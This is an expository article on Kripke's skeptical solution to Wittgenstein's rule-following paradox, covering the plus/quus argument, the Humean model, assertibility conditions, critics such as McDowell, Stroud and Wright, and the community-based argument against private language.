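# Kripke's Skeptical Solution to the Rule-Following Paradox

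## The paradox and the idea of a skeptical solution

The rule-following paradox is a problem in the philosophy of language about what determines that a speaker means one thing by a word and not another. It takes its name from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and most current discussion goes back to Saul Kripke's short book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the book's second chapter, a skeptic argues that no fact about a speaker settles what the speaker means. In the third, Kripke sets out a "skeptical solution", which grants the skeptic this point but tries to save ordinary talk of meaning.

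Kripke offers "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him". He does not endorse the argument or the solution as his own, and he does not insist that Wittgenstein would have recognized them. Commentators therefore attribute the book's views to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", who may differ from both men.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that a speaker has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums, and Kripke picks 57 for convenience.) Someone now asks for 68 + 57, and the speaker works it out and answers "125". This seems right in two ways. 125 is the sum of the two numbers, and "+", as the speaker has always used it, stands for addition. The skeptic has no quarrel with the arithmetic, only with the claim about "+". Perhaps the speaker has always used the sign for a different function, quus:

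x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the speaker has done fits plus and quus equally well. If the speaker meant quus, "5" is consistent with past usage and "125" is a mistake.

Kripke admits that the suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false, and the skeptic asks what that fact is. The same problem arises for words outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in the *Introduction* to a volume for the book's fortieth anniversary, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there. If a speaker has never visited the tower, their past use of "table" fits both the ordinary meaning and "tabair".

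The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic grants the speaker a perfect memory of past use, faultless reasoning, and access to every relevant fact of mind and behavior. The skeptic then demands a fact that makes it the case that the speaker meant plus and not quus. This fact must also show why the speaker is justified in answering "125" rather than merely guessing.

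Because the speaker has all this access, most readers take the challenge to be about what facts exist, not what anyone can know. Kripke says that even an omniscient God would find no fact that determines whether the speaker meant plus or quus, and he calls the mention of God "merely a dramatic device". Alexander Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, defends this reading against Hannah Ginsborg, who gives questions of knowledge a larger role. On Ginsborg's account, the skeptic first shows that the speaker does not know that "125" accords with past use, and then argues that someone who does not know how to continue using a sign means nothing by it. On both readings, the argument leads to the conclusion that no one means anything by their words, and the skeptical solution has to stop the argument before it reaches that conclusion.

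The skeptic can also challenge the natural reply that the speaker learned a procedure for adding x and y, which is to count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count the result. The speaker has applied "count" to only finitely many heaps, so perhaps "count" meant quount, which agrees with counting for small heaps and differs from it for large ones. The skeptic can raise the same doubt about any further instruction meant to fix the meaning of "count", and about a mental image or formula in the speaker's head, since each can be interpreted in more than one way.

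Past use is the weakest of the remaining candidates, because the skeptic designed quus to agree with all of it. Dispositions look better, since a speaker who had never met 68 + 57 may still have been disposed to answer "125". But some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so the skeptic defines a new function that matches addition wherever the speaker has a disposition to answer and gives 5 everywhere else. One could appeal instead to what the speaker would say with a larger brain and a longer life, but nobody knows what that is, and stipulating that the speaker would carry out the intention to add assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If their answers determined what they meant, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly computing some odd function. Kripke mainly objects that a disposition concerns what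 the speaker will say, while meaning addition concerns what the speaker should say. Finally, one might hold that meaning addition is a primitive state, not made up of anything else. Kripke allows that this may be irrefutable but calls it desperate. Such a state would have to fit in a finite mind and yet determine infinitely many answers in advance, and the speaker would have to know what it determines without working it out.

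These arguments are not equally strong. In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) replies that a brittle glass would break if someone struck it on a rock near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a speaker might be disposed to accept whatever answer results from repeating the usual steps often enough, even for enormous sums. Blackburn still agrees with Kripke that dispositions alone do not supply a standard of correctness. If he is right, the case against dispositional accounts rests mainly on the demand for justification, and philosophers disagree about what that demand means. Some take it to mean that speakers are obliged to use words in certain ways, while others deny that meaning imposes any such obligation.

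### Two conclusions and two kinds of solution

Miller reduces the skeptic's reasoning to a short argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If a speaker means addition by "+", then some fact about the speaker's mental life, dispositions or social history makes this so.
2. No such fact makes it so.
3. Therefore the speaker does not mean addition by "+".

George Wilson named two claims that readers of Kripke had often failed to distinguish. The basic skeptical conclusion, which extends step 2 to all words, is that no fact about a speaker fixes the standard that governs the speaker's use of a word. The radical skeptical conclusion, which extends step 3 to all words, is that no one ever means anything by any word. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if step 1 is also assumed. Kripke's Wittgenstein traces that step to classical realism, the view that a sentence has meaning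 because it is linked to a possible fact that would make it true. Kripke finds this view in Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*. For a classical realist, "Jones means addition by '+'" is true only if there is a fact of Jones's meaning addition. If there are no facts of that kind, no sentence of that form is ever true.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion because he thinks the skeptic has ruled out every candidate fact. He calls the radical conclusion "incredible and self-defeating". If no word means anything, then the skeptic's own premises and conclusion mean nothing either. So something in the argument must be wrong, and since he has already conceded step 2, he rejects step 1 and classical realism with it.

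In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, McDowell (1984) observes that someone who says that no fact could constitute its being the case that P seems barred from going on to assert P. He points out that even Michael Dummett, a leading critic of realism, relies on this principle when he asks what could constitute the kind of understanding that realists attribute to speakers. Kripke's Wittgenstein therefore needs to explain how "Jones means addition" can be a proper thing to say when no fact constitutes Jones's meaning addition. He begins by asking when speakers are justified in saying it and what use the practice has in their lives.

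A straight solution to a skeptical problem supplies what the skeptic says is missing. The dispositional theory and the appeal to a primitive state both attempt this, and Verheggen reports that much of the work on Kripke's problem since the 1980s has tried to repair the dispositional theory. A skeptical solution grants that the skeptic is right about what is missing, but argues that the ordinary practice of saying what people mean "need not require the justification the sceptic has shown to be untenable", as Kripke puts it. On this view, the skeptic has refuted a philosophical account of meaning but left the practice unaffected.

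### The model in Hume

Kripke takes both the phrase "skeptical solution" and its pattern from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves, an observer sees one event and then another. However closely the observer looks at this single pair, they find no power or necessary connection. "We only find, that the one does actually, in fact, follow the other", Hume writes. Yet he does not ask people to stop talking about causes. Hume thinks that after people have seen many events of one kind followed by events of another, custom leads them to expect the second kind whenever they meet the first.

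On Kripke's reading of Hume, we can say that event *a* caused event *b* only if *a* belongs to a kind A and *b* to a kind B, and events of kind A are regularly followed by events of kind B. The notion of cause does not apply to a pair of events considered alone. Kripke calls this the impossibility of "private causation", a phrase meant to recall private language. Kripke's Wittgenstein rules out private language for a similar reason, since nothing about a speaker considered alone amounts to meaning addition. We can still talk of what a speaker means if we consider the speaker together with other speakers, just as we can talk of causes if we consider a pair of events together with other pairs.

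Hume and Kripke's Wittgenstein also both question a link between past and future. Hume asks how a past event could necessitate a later one, and how past experience could justify a prediction. Kripke's skeptic asks how what a speaker meant yesterday could determine what the speaker ought to say today. Hossein Khani's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* places this question at the center of the argument.

Hume's own text fits the comparison less neatly. Blackburn notes that "Sceptical Solution of these Doubts" is Hume's title for Section V of the *Enquiry*, which replaces reasoning from experience with custom. The account of causation that Kripke needs comes in Section VII, where Hume does not use the phrase. Blackburn also distinguishes two responses to a skeptical argument of this kind. A philosopher might say that causal statements report less than people supposed, perhaps only a regularity, or that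 they report no facts and instead express a habit of expectation. Blackburn thinks the second is the more plausible reading of Hume, and adds that on this reading ordinary people may still be quite right to talk as if there were causal facts. Wright (1984) also starts from Hume, and from the distinction between statements fit to express real matters of fact and sentences that merely share their grammar. Appealing to Hume therefore does not settle whether Kripke's Wittgenstein leaves room for facts about meaning.

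Colin McGinn makes a more damaging complaint in *Hume, Wittgenstein, and Kripke*, where he denies that Hume held the view Kripke attributes to him. McGinn quotes many passages in which Hume speaks of "secret powers" and of a force that is "entirely concealed from us". On this reading, necessary connections exist in the objects, in each single case, but human beings cannot perceive or define them. A cause could then operate once and never again, and God, who knows the powers, could infer the effect from the cause alone. The matching view of meaning would be that each speaker really does mean something, by virtue of a fact whose nature no one grasps. Kripke's skeptic holds instead that even God would find no such fact. If McGinn is right about Hume, Kripke's comparison is historically wrong, but the skeptic's arguments about "+" would be unaffected because they use no premise about causation.

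### The dispute over §201

Kripke built his book on the opening of §201 of the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein writes there that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since whatever a person does will fit the rule on one interpretation and conflict with it on another, so that nothing a person does either accords or conflicts with the rule. In the next paragraph he says that this rests on a misunderstanding. In the argument we give one interpretation after another, each of which satisfies us for a moment until we think of another behind it. He concludes that one can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp when they obey or break rules in actual cases.

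McDowell argues that Kripke's reading cannot accommodate this second paragraph. He thinks the skeptic's argument assumes that to understand a sign is to put an interpretation on it. Anyone who accepts this must choose between two bad options. Either every interpretation needs a further one, and meaning disappears, or there is a last interpretation that cannot be reinterpreted, and understanding becomes a sort of ethereal machine. Wittgenstein attacks this second picture of understanding, and Kripke counts those attacks as support for the paradox. McDowell replies that the choice arises only for someone who accepts the assumption, so rejecting it leaves no paradox for a skeptical solution to solve.

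In *On Misunderstanding Wittgenstein*, Baker and Hacker (1984) similarly conclude from Wittgenstein's text and preparatory notebooks that the skeptical and Humean reading is very far from what he intended. In *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), they add that a real skeptic doubts whether we know what we mean, whereas Kripke's skeptic denies that we mean anything. They call this denial "conceptual nihilism" and find it unbelievable that Wittgenstein accepted its premises. Most early reviewers agreed that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein.

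Some of these objections do not apply to Kripke's reading. In §201, Wittgenstein describes a situation in which nothing accords or conflicts with a rule. This is the radical skeptical conclusion, and Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects it as firmly as Baker and Hacker do. He accepts only that the fact the skeptic asks for does not exist. He also agrees that the paradox comes from a misunderstanding, which Hossein Khani identifies as the classical realist explanation of meaning. Blackburn answers the general objection that Wittgenstein dismissed skepticism by arguing that a philosopher can use a skeptical argument to show that we have a wrong picture of some kind of fact, without doubting what we ordinarily claim to know.

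The remaining disagreement is about which misunderstanding Wittgenstein had in mind. The wording of §201 favors McDowell, since Wittgenstein mentions interpretation there but not truth conditions. In Kripke's favor, however, Harald Johannessen, in *Essay 4*, finds Kripke's central idea in Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, dictated in the early 1930s. Wittgenstein remarks there that if a pupil writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under 1, 2, 3, 4, the result accords with the rule for squaring, but also with any number of other rules. Johannessen also draws attention to the end of §201, which critics of Kripke tend to pass over, where Wittgenstein asks us to restrict the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another. In that sense, grasping a rule without interpreting it may be no more than acting on it without first putting it into other words. Kripke's Wittgenstein can accept this, since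 he holds that speakers in the end apply their rules blindly. Johannessen still thinks that Kripke misunderstood Wittgenstein's philosophy as a whole. Kusch, in *Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein*, goes further in Kripke's defense and argues against Baker and Hacker that the reading is "by and large, on target".

McDowell's objection matters whether or not Kripke read Wittgenstein correctly, because it promises to remove the skeptical problem itself. It is less clear how much of the problem it removes. It deals well with instructions, formulas and mental images, which the skeptic defeats by reinterpreting them. But the skeptic's main argument against dispositions relies on the difference between what a speaker will say and what the speaker should say. And if understanding is a state that determines correct use and needs no interpretation, it looks much like the primitive state that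 Kripke called desperate. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes a related worry seriously and is partly a response to the charge that McDowell brings back the platonism Wittgenstein had set out to undermine. McDowell can answer that the state seems mysterious only to someone who still expects it to be made up of something else. But the skeptic also asked how a speaker can know, without inference, what such a state requires in cases no one has yet considered, and rejecting interpretations does not by itself answer that.

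## Assertibility conditions in place of truth conditions

A classical realist explains a sentence's meaning by its truth condition, which is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. For example, speakers understand "The cat is on the mat" if they know that it is true when a certain cat is on a certain mat and false otherwise.

In the *Investigations*, as Kripke reads it, Wittgenstein replaces the realist's question with two others. When may speakers appropriately assert or deny the sentence? And what role and use does the practice of asserting and denying it in those circumstances have in their lives? Kripke calls the circumstances in which speakers may assert a sentence its assertibility conditions, or justification conditions. He describes this account as a "rough general picture" and does not try to make it a systematic theory.

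Kripke's Wittgenstein asks of every sentence when it may be asserted and what role asserting it plays in our lives, even for ordinary sentences such as "The cat is on the mat." Miller (2020) stresses this in *What is the Sceptical Solution?* because readers often compare the skeptical solution to expressivism in ethics. An expressivist holds that "Stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact, but still explains the meaning of "The table is heavy" by its truth condition. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up truth-conditional explanations of meaning for all sentences, so he does not treat meaning ascriptions as a special case.

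Kripke illustrates the method with an example from Wittgenstein. A customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. Kripke, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that circumstances like these license us to make utterances with numerals. The practice is also plainly useful, since customers get the number of apples they wanted. Nobody in the shop needs to know what kind of object the word "five" stands for. Boyd (2017), in *Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein*, notes Kripke's warning about saying that numerals "stand for numbers". We may say this, but we should not conclude that "five" works like "slab", a builder's word for a kind of stone, and differs only in naming something that is not in space.

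### When we may say that Jones means addition

Kripke's Wittgenstein now asks the same two questions about "Jones means addition by '+'". The answer depends on who is speaking. Jones may say "I mean addition" whenever he feels confident that he can give correct answers in new cases. He may also call a new answer correct simply because it is the one he is inclined to give. Other people can correct him on both points, but he does not have to consult his past intentions, and nothing deeper justifies the inclination.

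Smith cannot judge what Jones means from Jones's confidence, so he has to compare Jones's answers with his own. Smith may say that Jones means addition if they agree in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if Jones's mistakes are not bizarre. If Jones answers "115" to 68 + 57, Smith can see that Jones added each column and forgot to carry, so he has a reason to keep treating Jones as someone who adds. The answer "5" is not a slip in any procedure that Smith recognizes. Kripke does not say how many answers are enough, and he calls these conditions rough.

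Once the community has judged that Jones has mastered addition, it may start to take his word that he is following the rule. In a footnote that Miller quotes, Kripke says that Jones's sincere claim can then become a new criterion, so nobody has to repeat the original tests. Miller thinks this removes a difficulty faced by anyone who believes in facts about meaning, which is to explain how speakers can know such facts about themselves without inference. For Kripke's Wittgenstein, other people grant a speaker authority after the speaker has passed their tests.

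But Jones's side of the account may be too permissive. The blog post *Kripke's sceptical solution* (2022) imagines that Jones has read Kripke's book and has sometimes, for fun, answered "+" questions in philosophy classes as if the sign meant quus. He now wonders which function he means. Whichever it is, he will feel confident that he can go on, and on Kripke's condition this confidence entitles him to say "addition" even if he is about to answer "5". Other people would correct him after he answered, but this does not help him decide what to say beforehand. Kripke's condition suits speakers who have never considered an alternative to addition. For Jones, Kripke would have to add something, perhaps that Jones is inclined to say "addition" and not "quaddition" when asked.

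The practice is useful because people need to know whose sums they can trust. Miller remarks that one should be careful about lending money to someone who means quaddition. If Jones borrows 68 dollars and then another 57, his lender expects 125 back, but a quadder would think he owed 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the practice also helps customers tell grocers who count as they do from grocers with quus-like habits. When we say that Jones means addition, we tell one another that he will calculate as we do. In *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, Wright (1984) says that we thereby accept Jones into the community of people whose use of "+" we can generally depend on.

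### Turning the conditional around

People also say things like "If Jones means addition by '+', he will answer '125' when asked for 68 + 57." This seems to describe a state of Jones that guarantees his answer, and the skeptic has argued that there is no such state. Kripke's Wittgenstein does not want to give up the conditional, because he thinks it is essential to our concept of a rule. He therefore changes the way we read it. A conditional is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, which here gives us two sentences:

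If Jones means addition by "+", he will answer "125".

If Jones does not answer "125", he does not mean addition by "+".

A classical realist starts with the conditional "If Jones means addition by '+', he will answer '125' when asked for 68 + 57" and looks for something in Jones that makes it true. Kripke's Wittgenstein starts with the contrapositive and treats it as a test, so anyone who says that Jones means addition must be prepared to take it back if Jones answers "5". Kripke models this on a Humean reading of causal claims, on which someone who says that events of one kind cause events of another must withdraw the claim if the first kind occurs without the second. In both cases, the speaker takes on a commitment without describing any hidden power.

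The test has to allow for ordinary slips, because otherwise a single forgotten carry would show that Jones did not mean addition. Slips were a problem for the dispositional theory, which had to say which of a speaker's answers were mistakes without assuming that the speaker meant addition. Kripke's Wittgenstein can leave this to Smith's judgment in each case, because he is describing how people apply the test, not defining what it is to mean addition.

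With this change, Kripke's Wittgenstein also holds that people simply agree that 68 + 57 is 125, and that we can talk about them meaning addition only because they do. This reverses the familiar explanation that they agree because they have all grasped the same concept.

### Why these are not Dummett's assertibility conditions

Kripke introduces the two questions with a quotation from Michael Dummett, who found in the *Investigations* an implicit rejection of the view that we explain meaning by stating truth conditions. Dummett is known for using assertibility differently. He doubted that anyone could show that they understood a truth condition that might hold even if no possible evidence could show that it did. As Wright (2012) describes the view associated with Dummett, to know what a sentence means is to know when asserting it is justified. On this view, an assertion is justified by having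 evidence for it.

Miller argues that Kripke's Wittgenstein must not be using "assertibility condition" in Dummett's sense. An assertibility condition in that sense, according to Miller, is a circumstance that gives us evidence that a sentence's truth condition holds. For example, wet windows and paving stones justify someone in saying that it is raining, because rain makes them wet. If Jones's answers justified "Jones means addition" in the same way, they would have to be evidence of a further fact, that he means addition. The skeptic has argued that there is no such fact, so the ascription would always be false, however good the evidence for it seemed.

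In 1978 Dummett restated his view, proposing to keep truth conditions but restrict truth to what people can in principle recognize. Miller points out that this restriction would make it harder to answer the skeptic. If only a recognizable fact could make "Jones means addition" true, the skeptic would have fewer candidates to rule out.

For Kripke's Wittgenstein, Jones's agreement with us justifies us in saying that he means addition, but it is not evidence of some underlying fact. Meaning addition does not consist in this agreement either. Kripke says that he is not looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for following a rule, since those would amount to a straight solution.

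Kripke's Wittgenstein needs to ask what use a practice has, as well as when people assert a sentence, because he has given up truth conditions. A classical realist can say that wet windows justify talk of rain because of how they are connected to rain. Kripke's Wittgenstein cannot explain the justification that way, but he can say that people gain something by having a practice in which such circumstances count as good enough to justify the assertion. He leaves it unclear what kind of justification this is. Boyd observes that we may call an assertion unwarranted because the speaker does not believe it or because the speaker believes it without grounds, and that it is not clear which he means.

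### Is there anything left to assert?

Barry Stroud, in a paper that Miller discusses at length, objects that without truth conditions "there would seem to be nothing for us to assert". He asks what we are justified in asserting when the assertibility conditions for "Jones means addition" hold, if that sentence has no truth condition.

Stroud thinks that, for meaning ascriptions, we cannot get out of the problem by saying only that speakers are justified in using certain words assertively, without saying what the words mean. Using the words "He means plus by that sign" assertively is not enough to assert that someone means plus. The words must also have a definite meaning, and Kripke's Wittgenstein has conceded that there is no fact of their having one.

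Miller accepts that Kripke's Wittgenstein could describe the assertive use of sentences without first knowing what they mean. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson both took this approach when they tried to identify when speakers assent to a sentence or hold it true. Kripke's Wittgenstein could then explain what people gain from using the words like that. Stroud will reply that the description leaves out the meaning of the words. Miller concludes that this reply begs the question, because it assumes that meaning requires a truth condition, which Kripke's Wittgenstein denies.

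This is a fair answer to Stroud's argument, although it does not show that a description of use is enough. The grocer example makes that easier to believe, because once we have described how the grocer uses "five" and what the customer gets from it, it is hard to say what we have left out. The sense that something is missing is stronger with "Jones means addition", because the sentence seems to be about Jones and not about our dealings with him.

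*The Meaning of Meaning Ascriptions* (2024) tries to supply what Stroud finds missing. It agrees that these sentences get their meaning from their assertibility conditions but holds that they still represent states of affairs. We can use the assertibility conditions to determine when two expressions are synonymous, and then pick out the states of affairs with a definition by abstraction. The standard example of such a definition defines the direction of a line by saying that two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. If this works, we have something to assert. But the skeptic would then have failed to show that there are no facts about meaning, and we would no longer need a skeptical solution.

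### Plus or times?

Stroud also argues that the conditions are too general. If we know only that everyone in a community uses "otiose" in the same way, we are not justified in saying that it means *functionless*. Similarly, Jones may use both "+" and "×" as his community does, so his conformity does not explain why we are entitled to say that he means *plus* by "+" rather than *times*.

Miller agrees that this would be a serious defect and tries to make the conditions more specific. We might say that Jones means addition by "+" if he gives the answers the community gives when it judges that "+" means addition. But Kripke's Wittgenstein cannot take judgments about meaning for granted, so Miller refers only to the words that people are disposed to utter. We may say that Jones means addition by "+" when he gives the answers the community gives when it is disposed to assert the sentence "'+'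 means addition". For 68 + 57, that answer is "125". If the community were disposed to assert "'+' means times", it would answer "3876", which is 68 times 57, so the two ascriptions have different assertibility conditions.

Miller admits that this goes beyond anything Kripke explicitly says. He also mentions a simpler possibility. We can always assert that we mean plus by "+", and we can say the same of Jones if he uses the sign as we do. The longer version has the advantage of also covering people who mean something unusual. We may say that Jones means quaddition if he answers as we would if we were disposed to assert "'+' means quaddition".

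Timothy Williamson objected to Miller that such a condition is circular. We are to imagine a community that asserts "'+' means quaddition". But in that community the word "quaddition" might mean something else, and then the community's answers would not match Jones's. To rule this out, it seems that we have to assume that "quaddition" keeps its meaning, and so rely on facts about meaning. Miller replies that we can hold fixed how the community uses the word, as long as we describe this use without mentioning what anyone means or thinks. He adds that he is making an empirical claim about when people are disposed to say certain things, not analyzing meaning.

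### What fixes the assertibility conditions?

Wright applies the skeptic's argument to assertibility conditions themselves. Suppose that Smith yesterday associated with "Jones means addition by '+'" the conditions that Kripke describes. The skeptic can ask what made this so. Smith had used the sentence only finitely many times, and his use also fits a different condition, on which he may say that Jones means addition if Jones gives sums until the end of the year and quums after that. The skeptic can reinterpret any thoughts Smith had about how to use the sentence as easily as he can reinterpret an instruction to count marbles. If nothing settled which conditions Smith associated with the sentence, nothing settles it for anyone else. Kripke's Wittgenstein then seems to have no truths about assertibility conditions to appeal to. Wright thinks that once the skeptic's argument is accepted, there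 is no hope of limiting the damage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this charge a general form. If a sentence has any function at all, there are correct and incorrect ways to use it. Something must then determine that one condition for correct use applies to the sentence, and not another that differs in cases nobody has yet met. The encyclopedia's example is "Let's write a fugue!", said by someone called Glenn, which expresses a plan and does not even appear to state a fact. We would like to say that Glenn uses the sentence correctly if and only if he plans to write a fugue. But everything he has done so far also fits a condition under which, from some future date, he uses it correctly if and only if he plans to write a novel. To rule out the second condition, we seem to need the kind of fact that the skeptic says does not exist.

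Boyd replies that Wright's argument depends on the premise that if Smith associated a certain condition with a sentence, some fact about his behavior or mental life must have made this so. Kripke's Wittgenstein can reject this premise, since he has already rejected the same assumption about meaning. He can say that "Smith associates this condition with that sentence" does not state a fact about Smith and can be true without such a fact. Boyd still wants the account of assertibility conditions to be an objective claim about language, so he holds that sentences of the form "This expression is warranted in that condition" do state facts.

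Miller thinks this combination is very implausible. If assertibility conditions are something like rules for using expressions, Boyd has to say there are facts about which uses comply with a rule but no facts about anyone following one. Miller finds it paradoxical that a rule could determine what complies with it if nobody could follow it, even in principle. He also notes that Kripke moves directly from the claim that nobody follows rules to the claim that nothing accords or conflicts with them.

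This rejoinder counts against the facts Boyd wants to keep, but not against his rejection of Wright's premise. Kripke's Wittgenstein could say that sentences about warrant don't state facts either, and that people simply find it useful to assert them in certain circumstances. This would be consistent, but his description of the practice would then have no firmer basis than the practice itself.

Miller answers Wright differently. He thinks Wright's argument works only against assertibility conditions in Dummett's sense, whereas Miller takes them to be circumstances in which speakers are disposed to assert a sentence. The skeptic never denied that people have dispositions, only that dispositions determine what they mean. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames its charge in terms of correct use of any kind, so the charge does not depend on Dummett's notion. To answer it, Miller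 would have to say that once we have described what speakers are disposed to assert, there is no further question about which of their assertions are correct. Kripke's talk of "license" and justification suggests that there is. If Kripke means only that other speakers accept the assertion, he can avoid the charge, but he then has to find the difference between correct and incorrect use in how speakers accept and correct one another's assertions.

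## The community and the argument against private language

Kripke's Wittgenstein looks for the difference between correct and incorrect use in the way speakers accept and correct one another's assertions. He argues that this difference disappears if we consider a person alone, and that a private language is therefore impossible. The argument has three premises:

1. We can say that Jones follows a rule only if we can distinguish what is right from what seems right to Jones.
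2. We can draw this distinction only if "This is right" and "This seems right to Jones" have different assertibility conditions.
3. If we consider Jones alone, the two sentences have the same assertibility conditions.

It follows that we cannot say that Jones, considered alone, follows a rule.

### When nobody else can disagree

A rule sets a standard only if someone can think they are following it and be mistaken. Wittgenstein says this in §202 of the *Investigations*: "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule".

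The second premise depends on giving up truth conditions. A classical realist could say that "This is right" and "This seems right to Jones" have different truth conditions, even if nobody is ever justified in asserting one without the other. Kripke's Wittgenstein can't say this, so he has to look at when people assert the two sentences. Hossein Khani notes that Kripke therefore treats the impossibility of private language as a consequence of the skeptical solution, not as an independent argument.

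To explain the third premise, Miller imagines that Jones has been alone since birth. Jones may assert "'125' is the correct answer to 68 + 57" when he is confidently inclined to answer "125". He may assert "It seems to me that '125' is the correct answer" in exactly the same circumstances. The same goes for "I mean addition by '+'" and "It seems to me that I mean addition by '+'", since both require only that Jones feel confident he knows how to go on.

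One might object that Jones can still make a mistake by departing from his earlier intention for "+". Kripke replies that we cannot find such a mistake by looking at Jones's mind or behavior alone, because the skeptic has already argued that nothing about Jones makes a new answer accord with an old intention.

If Jones has neighbors, the conditions for saying that "125" is correct differ from those for saying that it seems correct to Jones. Speakers may call "125" correct when the community is confidently inclined to give that answer, whereas it seems correct to Jones when he is inclined to give it. If he forgets to carry and answers "115", his answer seems right to him, but the others can say that it is wrong.

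### Agreement and form of life

Jones's neighbors can correct him only if they mostly agree with one another. If everyone gave a different answer to 68 + 57, no answer would count as the one Jones should have given. Kripke says our practice of ascribing meaning survives only because of "the brute fact that we generally agree". He uses Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for the responses in which people agree and the way these responses fit into their other activities. Creatures who all gave quus-like answers would share a different form of life.

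Kripke calls the agreement brute because we cannot explain it by saying that everyone has grasped the same rule. The skeptic would ask what fact makes it true that they grasped this rule and not a similar one. The skeptic never denied that people have dispositions, so a neurologist might still explain why human brains tend to produce the same answers. But that explanation would not show that the answers are correct.

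Speakers must also be able to check whether they agree. This is easy with "table", because two people can look at the same table, but with "pain" they have to rely on behavior. Wittgenstein describes how adults teach a child who cries when hurt to use exclamations, and later sentences, in place of crying. The adults can judge that the child has learned the word because they can see when the child is hurt.

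Hossein Khani doubts that agreement is enough for meaning. A trainer can teach a parrot to say "green" when it sees green things, and its responses will then agree with ours, but we don't say that the parrot means anything. He rejects the reply that human dispositions are much more complex than a parrot's. Following Donald Davidson, he holds that a speaker must be able to judge that something is green, which requires having the concept and not just reacting to the color. Kripke's Wittgenstein can point out that the parrot doesn't do anything else with the word, such as fetch green apples when asked or correct someone who brings red ones. This explains why we treat the parrot differently, but Hossein Khani would still ask why doing more of these things should ever amount to having a concept.

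### Why the argument comes before §243

Before Kripke, most scholars took the private language argument to begin at §243 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein imagines a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else can understand it. In the best-known example, someone writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. Wittgenstein objects that the diarist has no criterion for using "S" correctly, because whatever seems right to the diarist will be right.

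Kripke thinks Wittgenstein has already reached his conclusion in §202, where he writes, "Hence it is not possible to obey a rule 'privately'". The word "hence" suggests that the argument came earlier, in the remarks on rules. On this reading, the later remarks apply a general result to sensations, where it is hard to believe because we are tempted to think that a person could give "S" a meaning just by attending to what they feel.

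If Kripke is right, the argument concerns any word at all, and its target is instead what he calls the "private model" of rule-following. On this model, we can analyze what it is for a person to follow a rule by looking only at facts about that person, without mentioning any community. The diarist's language is private because others cannot understand it, but a person who had always lived alone might use "+" in a way that any visitor could learn. According to Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Warren Goldfarb calls a language that depends on one speaker alone a "solitary language".

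Critics have often objected that Kripke's version of the private language argument would rule out even languages that merely happen to have one speaker, while Wittgenstein wanted to rule out only languages that others could never understand. Humphrey (1996), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language*, replies that these critics miss Kripke's distinction between being physically isolated and being considered in isolation, though he thinks Kripke's text is partly to blame.

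Blackburn has a different objection to Kripke's reading of §202. Wittgenstein says there that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it, and "hence" that nobody can obey a rule privately. Blackburn accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows. Wittgenstein has said that rules depend on practices, but he has not yet shown that a practice needs more than one person. Blackburn concludes that the case against private language needs the later remarks on sensation. The "hence" is still good evidence that Wittgenstein thought he had an argument by §202, even if Blackburn is right that it fails.

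### Robinson Crusoe

The distinction Humphrey mentions comes from Kripke's discussion of Robinson Crusoe. Kripke says that we can reject the private model and still count someone who is physically alone as a rule-follower. If we call Crusoe a rule-follower, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. We cannot call someone a rule-follower if we consider him in isolation, whether or not he lives on an island.

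Blackburn tests this with an example from Michael Dummett. A Crusoe who has been alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, though perhaps only with the help of diagrams he has drawn. We would naturally say that he follows rules. Blackburn agrees that we use our own criteria when we say this, but we do that whenever we describe anything. When we say that there is a tree on an uninhabited island, we use our own criteria for trees, yet we still think the tree would be there if nobody had ever thought about it. Blackburn sees no reason to treat Crusoe's rule-following differently.

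Kripke's Wittgenstein doesn't explain sentences about trees or about rule-following by truth conditions, so he can't answer that the tree is a fact and Crusoe's rule-following is not. He can answer that their assertibility conditions differ. To say that Crusoe follows a rule, we compare what he does with what we would do, whereas we can say that there is a tree on the island without comparing it with ourselves. Kripke's Wittgenstein could even agree that Crusoe would have followed rules if we had never existed, provided that we may apply our present criteria to that imagined case. Blackburn describes a similar position about causes, which differs from the ban on "private causation" that Kripke finds in Hume. On this position, two events could be cause and effect in a universe with no others, but in saying so we would be thinking about what would happen if there were more events like them.

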